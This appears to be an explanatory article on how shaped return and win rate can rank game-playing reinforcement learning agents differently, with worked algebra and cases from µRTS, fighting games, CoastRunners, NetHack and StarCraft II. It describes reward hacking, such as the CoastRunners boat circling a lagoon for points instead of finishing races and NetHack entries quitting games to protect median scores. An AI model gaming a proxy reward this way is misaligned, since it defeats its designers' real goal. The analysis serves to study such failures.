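# Shaped Return and Win Rate as Measures of Game-Playing Agents

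## What shaped return and win rate measure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Researchers use this method to train agents, which are programs that choose their own actions, for board games, fighting games and strategy games. Two common measures of how good an agent is are its win rate and its shaped return. The win rate is the share of games it wins. The shaped return is the total reward it collects in a game when the reward counts intermediate events, such as damage dealt or resources gathered, either in addition to the final result or instead of it. Better agents often score higher on both measures, but the two can also rank the same agents in opposite orders.

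### How an agent learns a game

At each time step, the agent observes the game, picks an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. Its policy is the rule that gives every available action a probability in each situation. A neural network usually computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's parameters. An episode is one game from start to finish.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most training methods discount it, which means that they multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ, at most 1, once per time step:

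G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected G, which is the average G over many games. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. The reward for winning is discounted most because it comes last. When researchers report a return as a score, they normally use the plain sum of rewards, with γ = 1, so the win can count for more in the score than it did in training.

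In policy gradient methods, a common family of training methods, the agent plays a batch of games with its current policy. For each action, the method compares the return that followed with what the agent usually gets from that situation. It raises the probability of actions that did better than usual and lowers the probability of those that did worse, and the agent plays the next batch. One complete training from one random starting point is called a training run, or seed, so "ten seeds" means ten agents of the same design, which may turn out quite differently.

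A two-player game also needs an opponent, which may be a scripted program that ships with the game or the agent itself. *Training intelligent adversaries using self-play with ML-Agents*, from the game engine maker Unity, describes self-play as training against the agent's current and past selves. An agent learns little from an opponent much stronger or weaker than itself, while a copy improves at the agent's own pace. But because the opponent changes during training, the same return or win rate can reflect different levels of skill at different times. Ding (2026) states formally in *Reinforcement Learning* that each player's return in a game depends on the other players' policies as well as its own.

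### Why designers pay for more than winning

The most direct reward for a game is the outcome reward, often called sparse reward: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, and nothing before the game ends. It matches the goal exactly, but it is hard to learn from early in training, when the agent acts more or less at random and almost never beats a competent opponent. If every game in a batch ends in a loss, every action leads to the same result, and a method that learns by comparing results cannot tell which actions were better. Even after a win, the method still has to work out which of perhaps thousands of actions contributed to it.

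In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) name both obstacles and report encountering them in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and attack. Their agents faced a weak opponent that chose its actions at random, with some preference for attacking and harvesting. Even so, agents trained on the outcome reward alone averaged −0.07 per game over ten seeds, about what they would have scored by drawing every game. Ding reports the same difficulty in fighting games, where standard algorithms could not learn to play well from a reward of +1 or −1 at the end of a bout.

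A shaped reward supplies feedback earlier. In µRTS, Huang and Ontañón gave 5 points for a win, 7 for each combat unit, 0.2 for each building, and 1 each for harvesting a resource, bringing it home, producing a worker, and issuing a valid attack order. They also gave a small amount for moving closer to the enemy base. An agent that plays randomly soon earns some of these rewards and can then learn to earn more.

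Agents can also learn from winning and losing alone. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that reached superhuman play using only the win/loss reward, even though its self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average. Shaping sped up early training but was not necessary. Self-play is probably part of the reason, since even a beginner wins about half of the decided games against a copy of itself. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged, but the µRTS rewards for units and attacks are not.

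### The two measures as formulas

Win rate is the simpler of the two. It is the probability that the agent wins against a given opponent, and one estimates it by counting:

win rate = games won ÷ games played

The definition of win rate includes the rules for draws and timeouts. Suppose an agent wins 40 games, draws 40 and loses 20. Its win rate is 40% if only wins count, 60% if a draw counts as half a win, and 67% if draws are excluded. Timeouts raise the same problem because someone has to decide how to count unfinished games. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) stopped each *StarCraft II* game after 30 minutes and declared a tie.

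When draws are possible, one agent can have a higher win rate than another but a lower average outcome reward. An agent with 40 wins, 40 draws and 20 losses averages +0.2 per game, while one with 50 wins and 50 losses averages 0. Without draws, the average outcome reward is 2 · P(win) − 1, so the agent with the higher win rate also has the higher average.

For the shaped return, it helps to split the reward into the part that depends on winning and everything else. Write w for the win bonus, the points the agent receives for a win. Then, without discounting,

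shaped return = w · P(win) + E[intermediate rewards]

where E stands for the average over many games. If the reward also charges a penalty for losing, and there are no draws, the same formula holds up to a constant, with w now the whole gap between what a win pays and what a loss costs. A designer who pays +5 for a win and −5 for a loss has in effect set w to 10.

Now take two agents, A and B, and let A be the one that wins more often. Write p for an agent's probability of winning and m for its average intermediate reward. B has the higher shaped return when

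w · p_B + m_B > w · p_A + m_A

and moving the terms around gives

m_B − m_A > w · (p_A − p_B).

In words, the measures disagree when B's gain in intermediate reward exceeds the win bonus times its loss in win probability.

Huang and Ontañón mention a chess reward of 1 point for each enemy piece captured, and note that an agent might learn to capture as many pieces as possible and still lose. Suppose a win also earns 5 points. Agent A wins 80% of its games and captures an average of 3 pieces per game, so its average shaped return is 5 × 0.8 + 3 = 7.0. Agent B wins 50% and captures an average of 6 pieces, so its return is 5 × 0.5 + 6 = 8.5. Compared with A, B gains 3 points from captures and loses 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points in win bonus. Choosing by return would therefore select B, even though A wins more games.

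The same two agents, playing exactly the same games, look different under other bonuses:

| Win bonus w | Shaped return of A (wins 80%) | Shaped return of B (wins 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 19.0 | 16.0 |

The break-even bonus is the gain in intermediate reward divided by the loss in win probability, here 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10. The same trade-off exists in the µRTS reward, which gives 7 points for a combat unit and 5 for a win. An agent that gave up a certain win to build one more combat unit would come out 2 points ahead. The reward would not penalize this trade, though agents may not make it, since building units also helps them win.

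Raising w makes shaped return and win rate agree on the order of more pairs of agents, but no value of w makes them agree on every pair. Suppose Agent C captures 6 pieces, like B, and wins 79% of its games, one percentage point less than A. The break-even bonus between A and C is 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300. The closer two agents are in win rate, the more easily a few captured pieces reverse their order, but the less win rate is lost by choosing the wrong agent.

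Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Win rate is the average return under a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, so the definition covers it. Over the set of all policies, two reward functions avoid being hackable only if they order every policy identically or if one of them gives all policies the same value. Suppose two agents win equally often, but one has a higher shaped return because it captures more pieces. If that agent very occasionally loses a game on purpose, its win rate drops just below the other's while its shaped return stays above. The same small change is possible among policies close to the best, so the two measures can disagree there too.

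It is unclear how much the theorem matters in practice, because it is about policies that exist but that training may never come near. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a later attempt to define the problem, rejects it as too restrictive to be useful. Experiments are more informative about the practical risk. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose, in five of them. In some known cases, both measures rise together at first, then the true one collapses while the other keeps rising, so early agreement is weak evidence of later agreement.

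### Where a disagreement comes from

When a paper or a training log shows return and win rate pointing in different directions, the reward is only one possible culprit.

In the chess example, the reward causes the disagreement. It favors captures, and B is good at captures, so playing more games would not bring the two measures into agreement. Comparing returns across different rewards is also misleading. If the designer doubles the reward for capturing a piece, A's return goes from 7.0 to 10.0 and B's from 8.5 to 14.5, though both agents play the same moves as before. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports a clear case outside games, in language models that search for answers to questions. One reward gave credit only for exactly correct answers, another also gave credit for partly correct ones, and another added a minimum of 0.1 for any well-formed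 answer, right or wrong. In the runs from one seed, the reward with the minimum produced the highest training reward, 0.358, and the lowest share of exact answers, 20.5%. The reward for exact answers alone produced 0.216 and 21.6%. The difference in exact answers is small enough to be chance. The difference in reward is too large to be chance, but it is almost useless for judging which model answers better.

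Shaped return and win rate also depend on the conditions under which they are measured. Researchers often take the return from the training log and the win rate from separate test games, which can differ in the opponents, the time limit, or how often the agent tries random actions. Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a manual page for the company's training toolkit, warns that cumulative reward may not be a meaningful measure of progress in adversarial games, because the same agent collects more against a weak opponent than against a strong one. Under self-play, the return can stay flat while the agent improves, because its opponent improves too. Win rate has the same weakness, since an agent playing an up-to-date copy of itself wins about half of the games that have a winner, regardless of its skill.

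The usual remedy is an Elo rating, a scale of playing strength that one fits to the results of many games among a pool of players. The difference between two ratings predicts the score:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

An Elo lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%, and a lead of 300 points about 85%. Elo puts results against different opponents on one scale, but it still summarizes wins and draws within a pool of players. An agent can hold a high rating in a pool whose players share a blind spot.

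Finally, the sample may be too small. An agent that wins half of its games in the long run will still win six or more out of ten about 38% of the time. Captured pieces also vary from game to game, and the standard error of either average, its typical distance from the true value, shrinks slowly as more games are played. Playing more games with the same two agents does not reduce the effect of luck in training; that requires more training runs.

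Shaped return and win rate may disagree because of the test conditions, chance, or the reward itself. A fairly easy way to distinguish these causes is to have finished agents play the same opponents under the same rules and compute both measures from the same games. If the disagreement disappears, it came from the conditions or from chance. If it persists as the number of games grows, the agents are receiving reward for something other than winning. Finding out whether the training method tends to produce such agents takes several training runs.

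### Games in which the points are the goal

All of this assumes that the designer wants the agent to win. Vinyals and colleagues call win, tie or loss "the real reward that we care about" in the full game of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which a player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. The running score that the game computes is much less sparse, but they say it correlates with winning only to some extent.

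The same researchers also released seven mini-games on small maps. In one, the agent steers two soldiers around a map to pick up as many mineral shards as it can. In another, it earns 10 points for each enemy it kills and loses 1 for each of its own soldiers that dies, with new enemies arriving whenever it clears the map. These games end when time runs out and have no win to count, so here a higher return means that the agent played better.

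## Fighting games: how large the bonus for winning must be

A fighting game pits two characters against each other until one runs out of health or time expires. Each round normally has a winner, and the health bars provide a running score, so researchers can easily check how closely points for damage follow wins. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, or standard set of tasks for comparing agents, built from five commercial fighting games, including *Street Fighter II* and *Mortal Kombat*. Agents can fight the games' built-in opponents or each other.

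### FightLadder's two rewards

The outcome reward in FightLadder is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The shaped reward, which the designers call dense, also pays for damage at every step. Ding, one of the designers, gives a formula that amounts to this:

reward = α × [λ × (health the opponent lost) − (health the agent lost) + bonus]

The factor α scales everything equally, so it never changes a ranking. The weight λ sets how much damage dealt counts compared with damage taken. By default it is 3 in *Street Fighter II*, *Fatal Fury 2* and *Mortal Kombat*, and 1 in the other two games. The bonus is applied only at the end. A winner's bonus grows with its own remaining health, and a loser's penalty grows with its opponent's remaining health.

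The designers added this reward because the outcome reward had proved too hard to learn from. According to Ding, they also chose it "to coincide with the win rate of the policy", so that a policy that beats another always has the higher expected shaped reward.

The designers trained an agent on the shaped reward using PPO, a standard policy gradient method, and a schedule that favored the hardest opponents. The agent beat each built-in *Street Fighter II* character almost every time and finished the whole game, with all its opponents in sequence, in over 60% of attempts. Ding describes the failure under the outcome reward without giving win rates, so it is hard to say how much the shaping helped.

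Results between trained agents were weaker. The designers compared five methods for training both fighters and rated the best agents alongside the built-in opponents. Agents from the top method had an Elo rating of 1682 when starting on the left and 1503 on the right, while the built-in opponents had ratings of 1395 and 1541. The top method also trained for more than ten times as many steps as the simplest one. New agents trained solely to beat the finished ones, called "exploiters", won between 88% and 100% of the time on average.

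Li and colleagues report that human players also beat the agents, mostly by defending and counterattacking. A reward that weights damage dealt three times as heavily as damage taken might well produce agents that attack too readily, but confirming that would require training agents with other values of λ. These results don't test the claim about expected reward either, because they measure wins, not shaped return.

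### When the more frequent winner earns less

The claim is true of a single round. Suppose the winner knocks out its opponent with m points of health left. It has dealt m more damage than it took. If the bonus is +B for a win and −B for a loss, the winner's return exceeds the loser's by (λ + 1)m + 2B, which is always positive.

It does not follow that the fighter who wins more rounds has the higher average return. Let an agent win a share p of its rounds by an average margin of M health points, and lose a smaller share q by an average margin of L. Take λ = 1 first. The agent's average return is

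pM − qL + (p − q)B

and its opponent's is the same number with the sign reversed. The agent therefore has the higher return only if this number is positive, which means

B > (qL − pM) ÷ (p − q).

A fighter might win 60% of its rounds by 10 health points and lose the other 40% by the full health bar of 100 points, without landing a blow. Over ten rounds, it gains 60 points from its six wins and loses 400 from its four losses, for a net loss of 340. Winning two more rounds than it loses adds 2B to its return. So B must exceed 170, more than the full health bar, for the better fighter to have the higher return.

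For other values of λ, the bound is (λ + 1) ÷ 2 times as large. FightLadder's default of 3 for *Street Fighter II* doubles it. The table keeps the margins at 10 and 100 and varies only how often the better fighter wins:

| Rounds won by the better fighter | B must exceed (λ = 1) | B must exceed (λ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 40 |
| 70% | 57.5 | 115 |
| 60% | 170 | 340 |
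| 55% | 395 | 790 |
| 51% | 2,195 | 4,390 |

As p approaches q, the denominator goes to zero while the numerator stays near 45, so the bound grows without limit. No single bonus ranks every pair correctly, as with captured pieces in chess.

This is less hopeless than it sounds. For any finite group of fighters with no two exactly level, a large enough bonus does exist. A designer can also decide how small a difference in win rate is worth caring about. If a full health bar is H points, there are no draws, and λ = 1, then a bonus of

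B = H(1 − d) ÷ (2d)

ranks every pair correctly when the better fighter's share of wins exceeds its share of losses by at least d. For a 60–40 split, d is 0.2 and a bonus of twice the health bar is enough. For 51–49 it takes 24.5 health bars. At that point the result of the round swamps the points for damage, and much of the difficulty of learning from the outcome reward probably returns.

A high λ also rewards fighters for trading hits. When both lose 10 health points in an exchange and λ = 3, each earns 3 × 10 − 10 = 20 points. With λ = 1, each earns nothing. Two agents training against each other with a high λ can therefore both raise their returns by trading hits, though they can't both win more often.

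### Which pairs FightLadder ranks correctly

FightLadder's bonus depends on the winner's remaining health instead of being a fixed B, so a narrow win earns a small bonus and a crushing defeat brings a large penalty. This makes the problem worse in the 60–40 example, because the better fighter's wins are all narrow and its losses are all crushing.

There is a condition that covers any bonus of this kind. For each round, take the gap between the winner's return and the loser's. The more frequent winner comes out ahead if

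(average gap in rounds it loses) ÷ (average gap in rounds it wins) < p ÷ q.

FightLadder's weights rank a fighter that wins 60% of rounds above its opponent as long as its losses are less than 1.5 times as lopsided as its wins, measured in this way. For a fighter that wins 90%, the limit is 9 times. The weights therefore rank a pair correctly whenever the better fighter's wins are at least as lopsided as its losses, and also when its losses are somewhat more lopsided, provided it wins often enough.

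Making such a bonus larger may not correct the ranking of the remaining pairs. Suppose it gives the winner k points for each point of health the winner has left and takes the same amount from the loser. The gap in a round is then (λ + 1 + 2k)m. Raising k multiplies the gaps in wins and losses by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. In the example, the ratio is 10 and the limit is 1.5, so no value of k corrects the ranking. Only a part of the bonus that does not depend on health can correct it. Ding specifies whether the bonus rises or falls with health but not its exact form, so it may contain such a part.

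The designers can reasonably reply that fighters like the one in the example may be rare, since a fighter that wins more rounds also tends to win them by more. The exceptions would be fighters with unusual styles, such as one that lands a single blow and guards its lead until time runs out, but loses badly when an opponent gets past its guard. The designers also present the weights as a feature, since users can adjust them to make an agent more or less aggressive. And because the designers judge finished agents by wins, a wrong ranking by return would affect training but not their published comparisons. These points support using the shaped reward for training, but they don't justify the word "always".

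### How much of the bonus reaches the learner

The algebra so far adds up rewards without discounting, but training discounts them. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers, 2026) reports training *Street Fighter II* agents with FightLadder's reward and default settings, which include a discount factor of 0.94. The game runs at 60 frames per second, and by default an agent makes one decision every 8 frames. If the discount applies once per decision, as is usual, a win ten seconds away is 75 decisions away and counts for about 1% of its points. A bonus of 200 then carries about as much weight as 2 points of damage now, so the agent mostly learns to come out ahead over the next few seconds.

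Nguyen and colleagues varied the time between decisions. Against the built-in character Ryu, agents won 74% of 100 games when they acted every 4 frames, 89% when they acted every 8 frames, and all 100 when they acted every 16 or 60 frames. They attribute this to the built-in opponent's vulnerability to a repeated move, which agents discover more easily when they make decisions less often. Discounting may also have contributed, since a bonus ten seconds away keeps about 54% of its value for an agent that decides once per second.

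The default settings also make the training curve harder to interpret. Two coefficients in the reward fall during training, one from 3.0 to 1.0 and the other from 1.0 to 0.0, so the same fight can earn a different number of points early in training than late. In the run whose curve Nguyen and colleagues show, average reward went up and the finished agent won 83% of its games against Ryu. Return and win rate were consistent in this run, but only for the opponent used in training. The agent that acted every 16 frames never lost to Ryu, but it won at most 5% of its games against ten of the eleven characters it had not met.

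### Rewards for different fighting styles

Some designers adjust the reward to make an agent fight in a particular way. In *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI*, Halina and Guzdial (2022) wrote three rewards by hand to create opponents of similar strength but different styles for FightingICE, a fighting game built for research. Each reward gave 1,000 points for a win, subtracted 1,000 for a loss, and subtracted 1 per time step to discourage stalling. The Aggressive agent also earned 100 points per hit. The Balanced agent earned the same but lost 50 whenever it took a hit, and the Counter agent earned 100 only for hitting an opponent who was in the middle of a move.

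Under the Aggressive reward, winning earns 2,000 points more than losing, which equals the reward for 20 hits. An agent that gives up ten percentage points of win rate loses 200 points per game on average, so landing a little over two extra hits per game would give it a higher return.

Halina and Guzdial trained three more agents by another route. These first earned reward for acting differently from one another, as judged by a neural network that tried to guess which of them had chosen each action. They then trained on wins and losses alone. All six agents met in a round-robin, with ten matches per pair:

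| Agent | Final training reward | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combo | Win or loss only | 42 | 8 | 0 |
| Balanced | Win or loss, hits dealt and taken | 26 | 24 | 0 |
| Sweeper | Win or loss only | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Counter | Win or loss, counter-hits | 22 | 28 | 0 |
| Rushdown | Win or loss only | 18 | 27 | 5 |
| Aggressive | Win or loss, hits dealt | 12 | 38 | 0 |

Aggressive, the agent rewarded for hits regardless of the damage it took, had the worst record and lost all ten of its matches against Counter. The agents that finished training on wins and losses won 60 of their 90 matches against the other group. This fits the worry about shaped rewards, but the evidence is weak because the groups also differed in their early training and each reward produced only one agent. The paper doesn't report shaped returns, so readers can't tell whether Aggressive scored well on its own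 reward while losing.

The ten matches per pair may also be less informative than they seem. Ten of the fifteen pairings ended exactly 10–0 or 5–5, and each agent started half its matches on each side. Plausibly, the starting side decided many matches and the rest were near repeats. Halina and Guzdial say that further games gave almost identical results, which fits this explanation.

In *Street Fighter II*, two agents trained to play in different styles won equally often in a small test. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, trained one agent with a reward based on changes in health and another with additional points for special moves, which require a precise sequence of buttons. The second used about 56% more special moves per round. Each won 8 of 12 matches against an earlier agent, although with so few matches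 the true win rates could be roughly 40% to 85%. They also trained a "newbie" agent, which is penalized for every special move, as an easy opponent for beginners, so a low win rate is not a defect in that agent.

### A fighting game without a health bar

The problem with margins does not arise in a game without them. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) adapts a minimalist fighting game in which a single special attack ends the round. The default reward is +10 for a win, −10 for a loss and 0 for a timeout. Designers can add points for breaking the opponent's guard and can choose to deduct them from the reward for winning, so that the agent receives part of that reward early. If all the points are deducted, and a loser must also give back its points for guard breaks, the shaped return equals the outcome reward, and shaped return and win rate cannot disagree.

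All the methods that McDonald and colleagues tested learned from the default reward, winning roughly 85–95% of rounds against an opponent that acted at random. So the outcome reward can be enough in a fighting game, at least in a simple one where agents receive positions and moves as numbers instead of screen images. But the agents almost never learned the directional special attack, which random play would produce about 0.001% of the time.

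They also became worse at beating an opponent that stood still. As training went on, they waited more and more for the other fighter to commit to a move, and more of these rounds ended in timeouts. Waiting makes sense against a dangerous opponent, since a timeout carries no penalty and a failed attack can lose 10 points. McDonald and colleagues point out that a game designer may still not want an opponent that refuses to start a fight.

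## CoastRunners, NetHack and full StarCraft II: the game's own score as reward

Many games keep their own score, which a designer can use as the reward instead of writing one. The game's makers chose the score to tell players how well they are doing, so it also looks safer than a hand-written reward. But human players who chase points usually also know what the game is about, while an agent trained on the score has only the score to guide it.

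### CoastRunners: the boat that never finishes

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company trained an agent on this score, assuming that an agent that scored highly would also race well.

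The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the course has 30 targets worth 100 points each, and a boat circling the lagoon hits three targets every ten seconds. A boat that races can collect at most 3,000 points before it crosses the finish line and stops scoring. The circling boat reaches 3,000 points after 100 seconds and earns another 300 every ten seconds until the game ends.

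The 20% figure is badly misleading on its own. The human players were presumably racing, so the agent beat them at something they weren't trying to do. OpenAI doesn't report how many races the agent finished, but a boat that circles finishes none, so it races worse than a beginner who finishes last.

DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best strategy, which can happen when shaping is not potential-based. With potential-based shaping and no discounting, a lap that returns the game to the same state earns no net shaping reward, because losses on one part of the lap cancel gains on another, whereas every lap of the lagoon earns more reward. DeepMind's wording suggests that a researcher added the reward, but according to OpenAI it came with the game and the mistake was to trust it.

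Probably no one could have spotted the problem by reading the scoring rules. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, points out that the agent would likely not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon. The same points per target could then have trained the agent to race.

### NetHack: a goal too rare to learn from

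The goal of NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, is to descend about 50 levels, take an amulet, carry it back to the surface and offer it at an altar, which players call ascending. Death is permanent, and every new game has a new dungeon. There is no opposing player, so an agent's win rate is the share of its games in which it ascends.

A winning game of NetHack takes hundreds of thousands of steps. An agent that presses keys nearly at random has no realistic chance of winning even once, so an outcome reward would give it nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises when the agent kills monsters, collects gold and goes deeper into the dungeon.

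In 2021, a public competition invited both trained agents and hand-written programs to try to win NetHack. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that it drew 631 submissions. The organizers ranked entries by number of ascensions, or wins, and broke ties by median score, then by mean score. Nobody ascended, so the median score decided the placings.

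Over a wide enough range, NetHack scores reflect skill. In a sample of 20,000 winning games by humans, the average score was 6.98 million. The best entry in the challenge had a median of 5,300, just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with a low score. About one in 20 of the best entry's games as a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, scored over 30,000, more than twice that minimum, but none of those games ended in a win.

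To improve their ranking, some entries stayed on the top levels, which protected weak characters from dangerous monsters but probably led many of them to starve, since an agent that doesn't explore runs out of food. Others quit once a game had reached a certain score. Quitting made sense because further points in a game already above the median do not change the median, and entries had limited time to complete all their games. The top neural entry quit 46% of its games, and the second-placed hand-written program quit 44%. Hambro and colleagues conclude that many teams improved their scores at the expense of progress into the dungeon.

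Hand-written programs took the top three places, and the best neural entry relied on hand-written rules to decide when to fight and when to explore. In those entries, people probably decided that the agent should stay near the surface. They knew that the aim was to ascend, but points decided the ranking. Dharna and colleagues write that high-scoring agents "learned to 'camp'" on early levels and kill monsters over and over, but learning is at best part of the explanation.

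The team behind that neural entry also reports that points come mostly from fighting. In a more recent game, depth alone earned few points. *Agent Plasticity* (2026), which measures how agents improve with practice, describes a run in which the language model Claude Opus 5.5 dug straight down to level 11 with a character that had gained no experience. The character died there with 576 points. After more practice, the agent reached 25,822 points in another game, where it waited until prayer was safe and then prayed to heal.

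Win rate would have been useless for ranking the 2021 entries, because none of them won a game. Each final evaluation ran 4,096 games, and zero wins in that many is compatible with any true win rate up to about 0.07%. Win rate also gives the same result for a program that sometimes reaches level 10 as for one killed by the first jackal it meets. The organizers suggested that a measure based on achievements during the game might work better than either win rate or the game's own score.

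### NetHack agents in 2026

BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, measures progress in NetHack by using records of human play to estimate how likely a player is to ascend after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level. A character who has just started has 0% progress, and one who has ascended has 100%. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains on changes in the game's score, but evaluates mainly with BALROG's progress measure because score does not always follow progress toward winning.

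This measure is better than score for comparing agents that never win, but its estimates are based on human players, who have usually become strong enough to survive at dungeon level 11 by the time they reach it. The agent that dug down and died had not, so its depth would overstate its chances. Killing monsters also raises a character's experience level, so an agent that stays and fights still makes some progress on this measure.

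On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack as a dwarven Valkyrie after 37,140 turns. Kenny, who set up the attempt, believes it is the first recorded win by an agent based on a language model (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). The agent wrote its own software for playing the game and won on its third attempt. One win in three attempts shows that the agent can win, but its true win rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

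Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) report a much higher success rate in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*. The search developed by their software-testing company, Antithesis, finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of randomly generated games. This differs from a usual win rate because a search can explore many continuations of the same game, while a player who dies has to start again in a new dungeon. Ryan and colleagues describe earlier wins by bots and AI agents as narrow, dependent on lucky dungeons and easier characters. A useful report of a NetHack win rate would therefore have to state which characters the agent played and whether it had only one life.

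### What StarCraft II's score counts

For the full game of StarCraft II, Vinyals and colleagues offered researchers a choice between the outcome reward and the Blizzard score. The score adds up the player's current resources, the upgrades it has researched, and its units and buildings, including those still under construction. Players see the score only at the end of a game, but researchers can read it at every step and use each change as the agent's reward.

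Mining the 50 minerals needed to train a soldier adds 50 points to the player's score. Training the soldier adds nothing, because it turns 50 points of minerals into 50 points of army. If the soldier dies, the player loses 50 points. Killing an enemy soldier lowers the enemy's score by 50 points but adds none to the player's.

The last case shows why the score is not zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Both players can raise their scores throughout the game by mining without fighting. Attacking puts points at risk and earns none directly, though it may save some later by removing enemies that would have attacked. Over a whole game, the changes in score add up to the final score minus the starting score, so the agent's undiscounted return measures how much it owns when the game stops. An early win leaves the agent less time to raise its score.

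Vinyals and colleagues trained agents with each reward against the easiest built-in opponent. They tried three network designs, with 100 different training settings for each. No agent won a game. With the Blizzard score, most agents kept their starting workers mining and built nothing. The most successful agent trained on outcomes played the Terrans, a faction that can lift its buildings off the ground, and it moved its buildings out of reach. The opponent often could not destroy them within the 30-minute limit, so the agent got 0 for a tie instead of −1 for a loss, although a win would have scored higher.

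### How the opponent changes the better reward

A year later, Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, trained agents that did win. To make the game easier to learn, they limited play to a small map and two types of combat unit, had the agents choose among command sequences common in expert games, and divided play between two networks, one for the base and one for battle. Every eight seconds, a controller chose which network would play. The agents faced the game's built-in opponents, which range from level 1 to level 10. Level 7 is the strongest that does not cheat.

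Pang and colleagues trained an agent on the Blizzard score against the level 2 opponent and plotted its score and win rate during training. The two were sometimes out of proportion, which they say happens especially against weak opponents. They suggest that an agent trying to raise its score may ignore a chance to attack the enemy base and so miss its best opportunity to win. This fits how the score works, but they do not report how many such chances the agent missed.

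The outcome reward had the opposite problem. It did about as well as Pang and colleagues' handwritten reward against weak opponents, but clearly worse against level 7, probably because wins were too rare to learn from, as in µRTS. When trained against level 7, an agent rewarded only for winning therefore won less often than one also rewarded for intermediate steps. The curves show the direction of both results more clearly than their size, but there is no reason to take one result more seriously than the other.

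The successful hand-written reward gave reward for buildings and for units such as workers and soldiers, and added a final reward for the result with a penalty for time. Another version took its intermediate rewards from detailed parts of the Blizzard score and did only slightly worse. It rewarded the base network for the value of units and buildings, also factoring in idle workers and production, and rewarded the battle network for the value of enemy units and buildings destroyed. So information from the game's score could train good agents once the reward also covered destroying the enemy and winning. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear which mattered most.

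Pang and colleagues' best agent won 93 of 100 test games against level 7. Another won 66 against level 7 but only 39 against level 5, partly because it tied many of its games against some of the other levels. It had trouble finding the last hidden buildings, which a player must destroy to win. Pang and colleagues note that its win rate would still be high if ties counted as victories. Whether they should depends on the purpose, but an agent that cannot finish a game has a real weakness that the Blizzard score would barely reflect.

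StarCraft II agents have since become far stronger, and AlphaStar challenged top human players in 2019. Recent work still judges them by results. *Compiled Agency* (2026) has AI coding agents write programs that play the game, and grades each program on an exam of 16 games. In one session, an early version passed all 16, while the version delivered at the end passed 12.

### When it pays to keep playing

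In all three games, points build up with time and activity, while the goal is an event that ends the game and with it the flow of points. Suppose an agent can win now and collect a win bonus w, or play on for n more steps and earn c points per step without ever winning. If the reward is not discounted, winning pays more only when

w > c · n.

The Blizzard score contains no win bonus, so w is 0 and the condition fails whenever resources are left to mine. The condition can also fail with rewards that researchers write themselves. In StarCraft II combat tasks, for example, agents let enemy shields recover so they could damage the shields again.

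Discounting changes the condition to

w > c · (1 − γⁿ) ÷ (1 − γ).

This limits what an agent can gain by waiting. With γ = 0.99, even an endless supply of points is worth no more than 100 steps' worth. But an agent can rarely win on the spot, and discounting also shrinks a bonus that lies some way off. The table gives the bonus needed when playing on earns 1 point per step for 5,000 steps and the route to a win earns nothing on the way:

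| Discount factor γ | Bonus needed if the agent can win now | Bonus needed if the win is 500 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.9999 | 3,935 | 4,137 |
| 0.999 | 993 | 1,638 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 15,220 |

A lower discount factor helps when the win is close. But when the win is 500 steps away, lowering the factor from 0.999 to 0.99 raises the necessary bonus about ninefold. A discount factor that makes a boat cross a nearby finish line could therefore make a StarCraft II agent less likely to start an attack.

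An agent could also collect points until just before the time limit and then win, which would not lower its win rate. This works only if it can still win at the end, and often it can't. In CoastRunners the other boats finish the race, and in StarCraft II the opponent uses the extra time to build an army.

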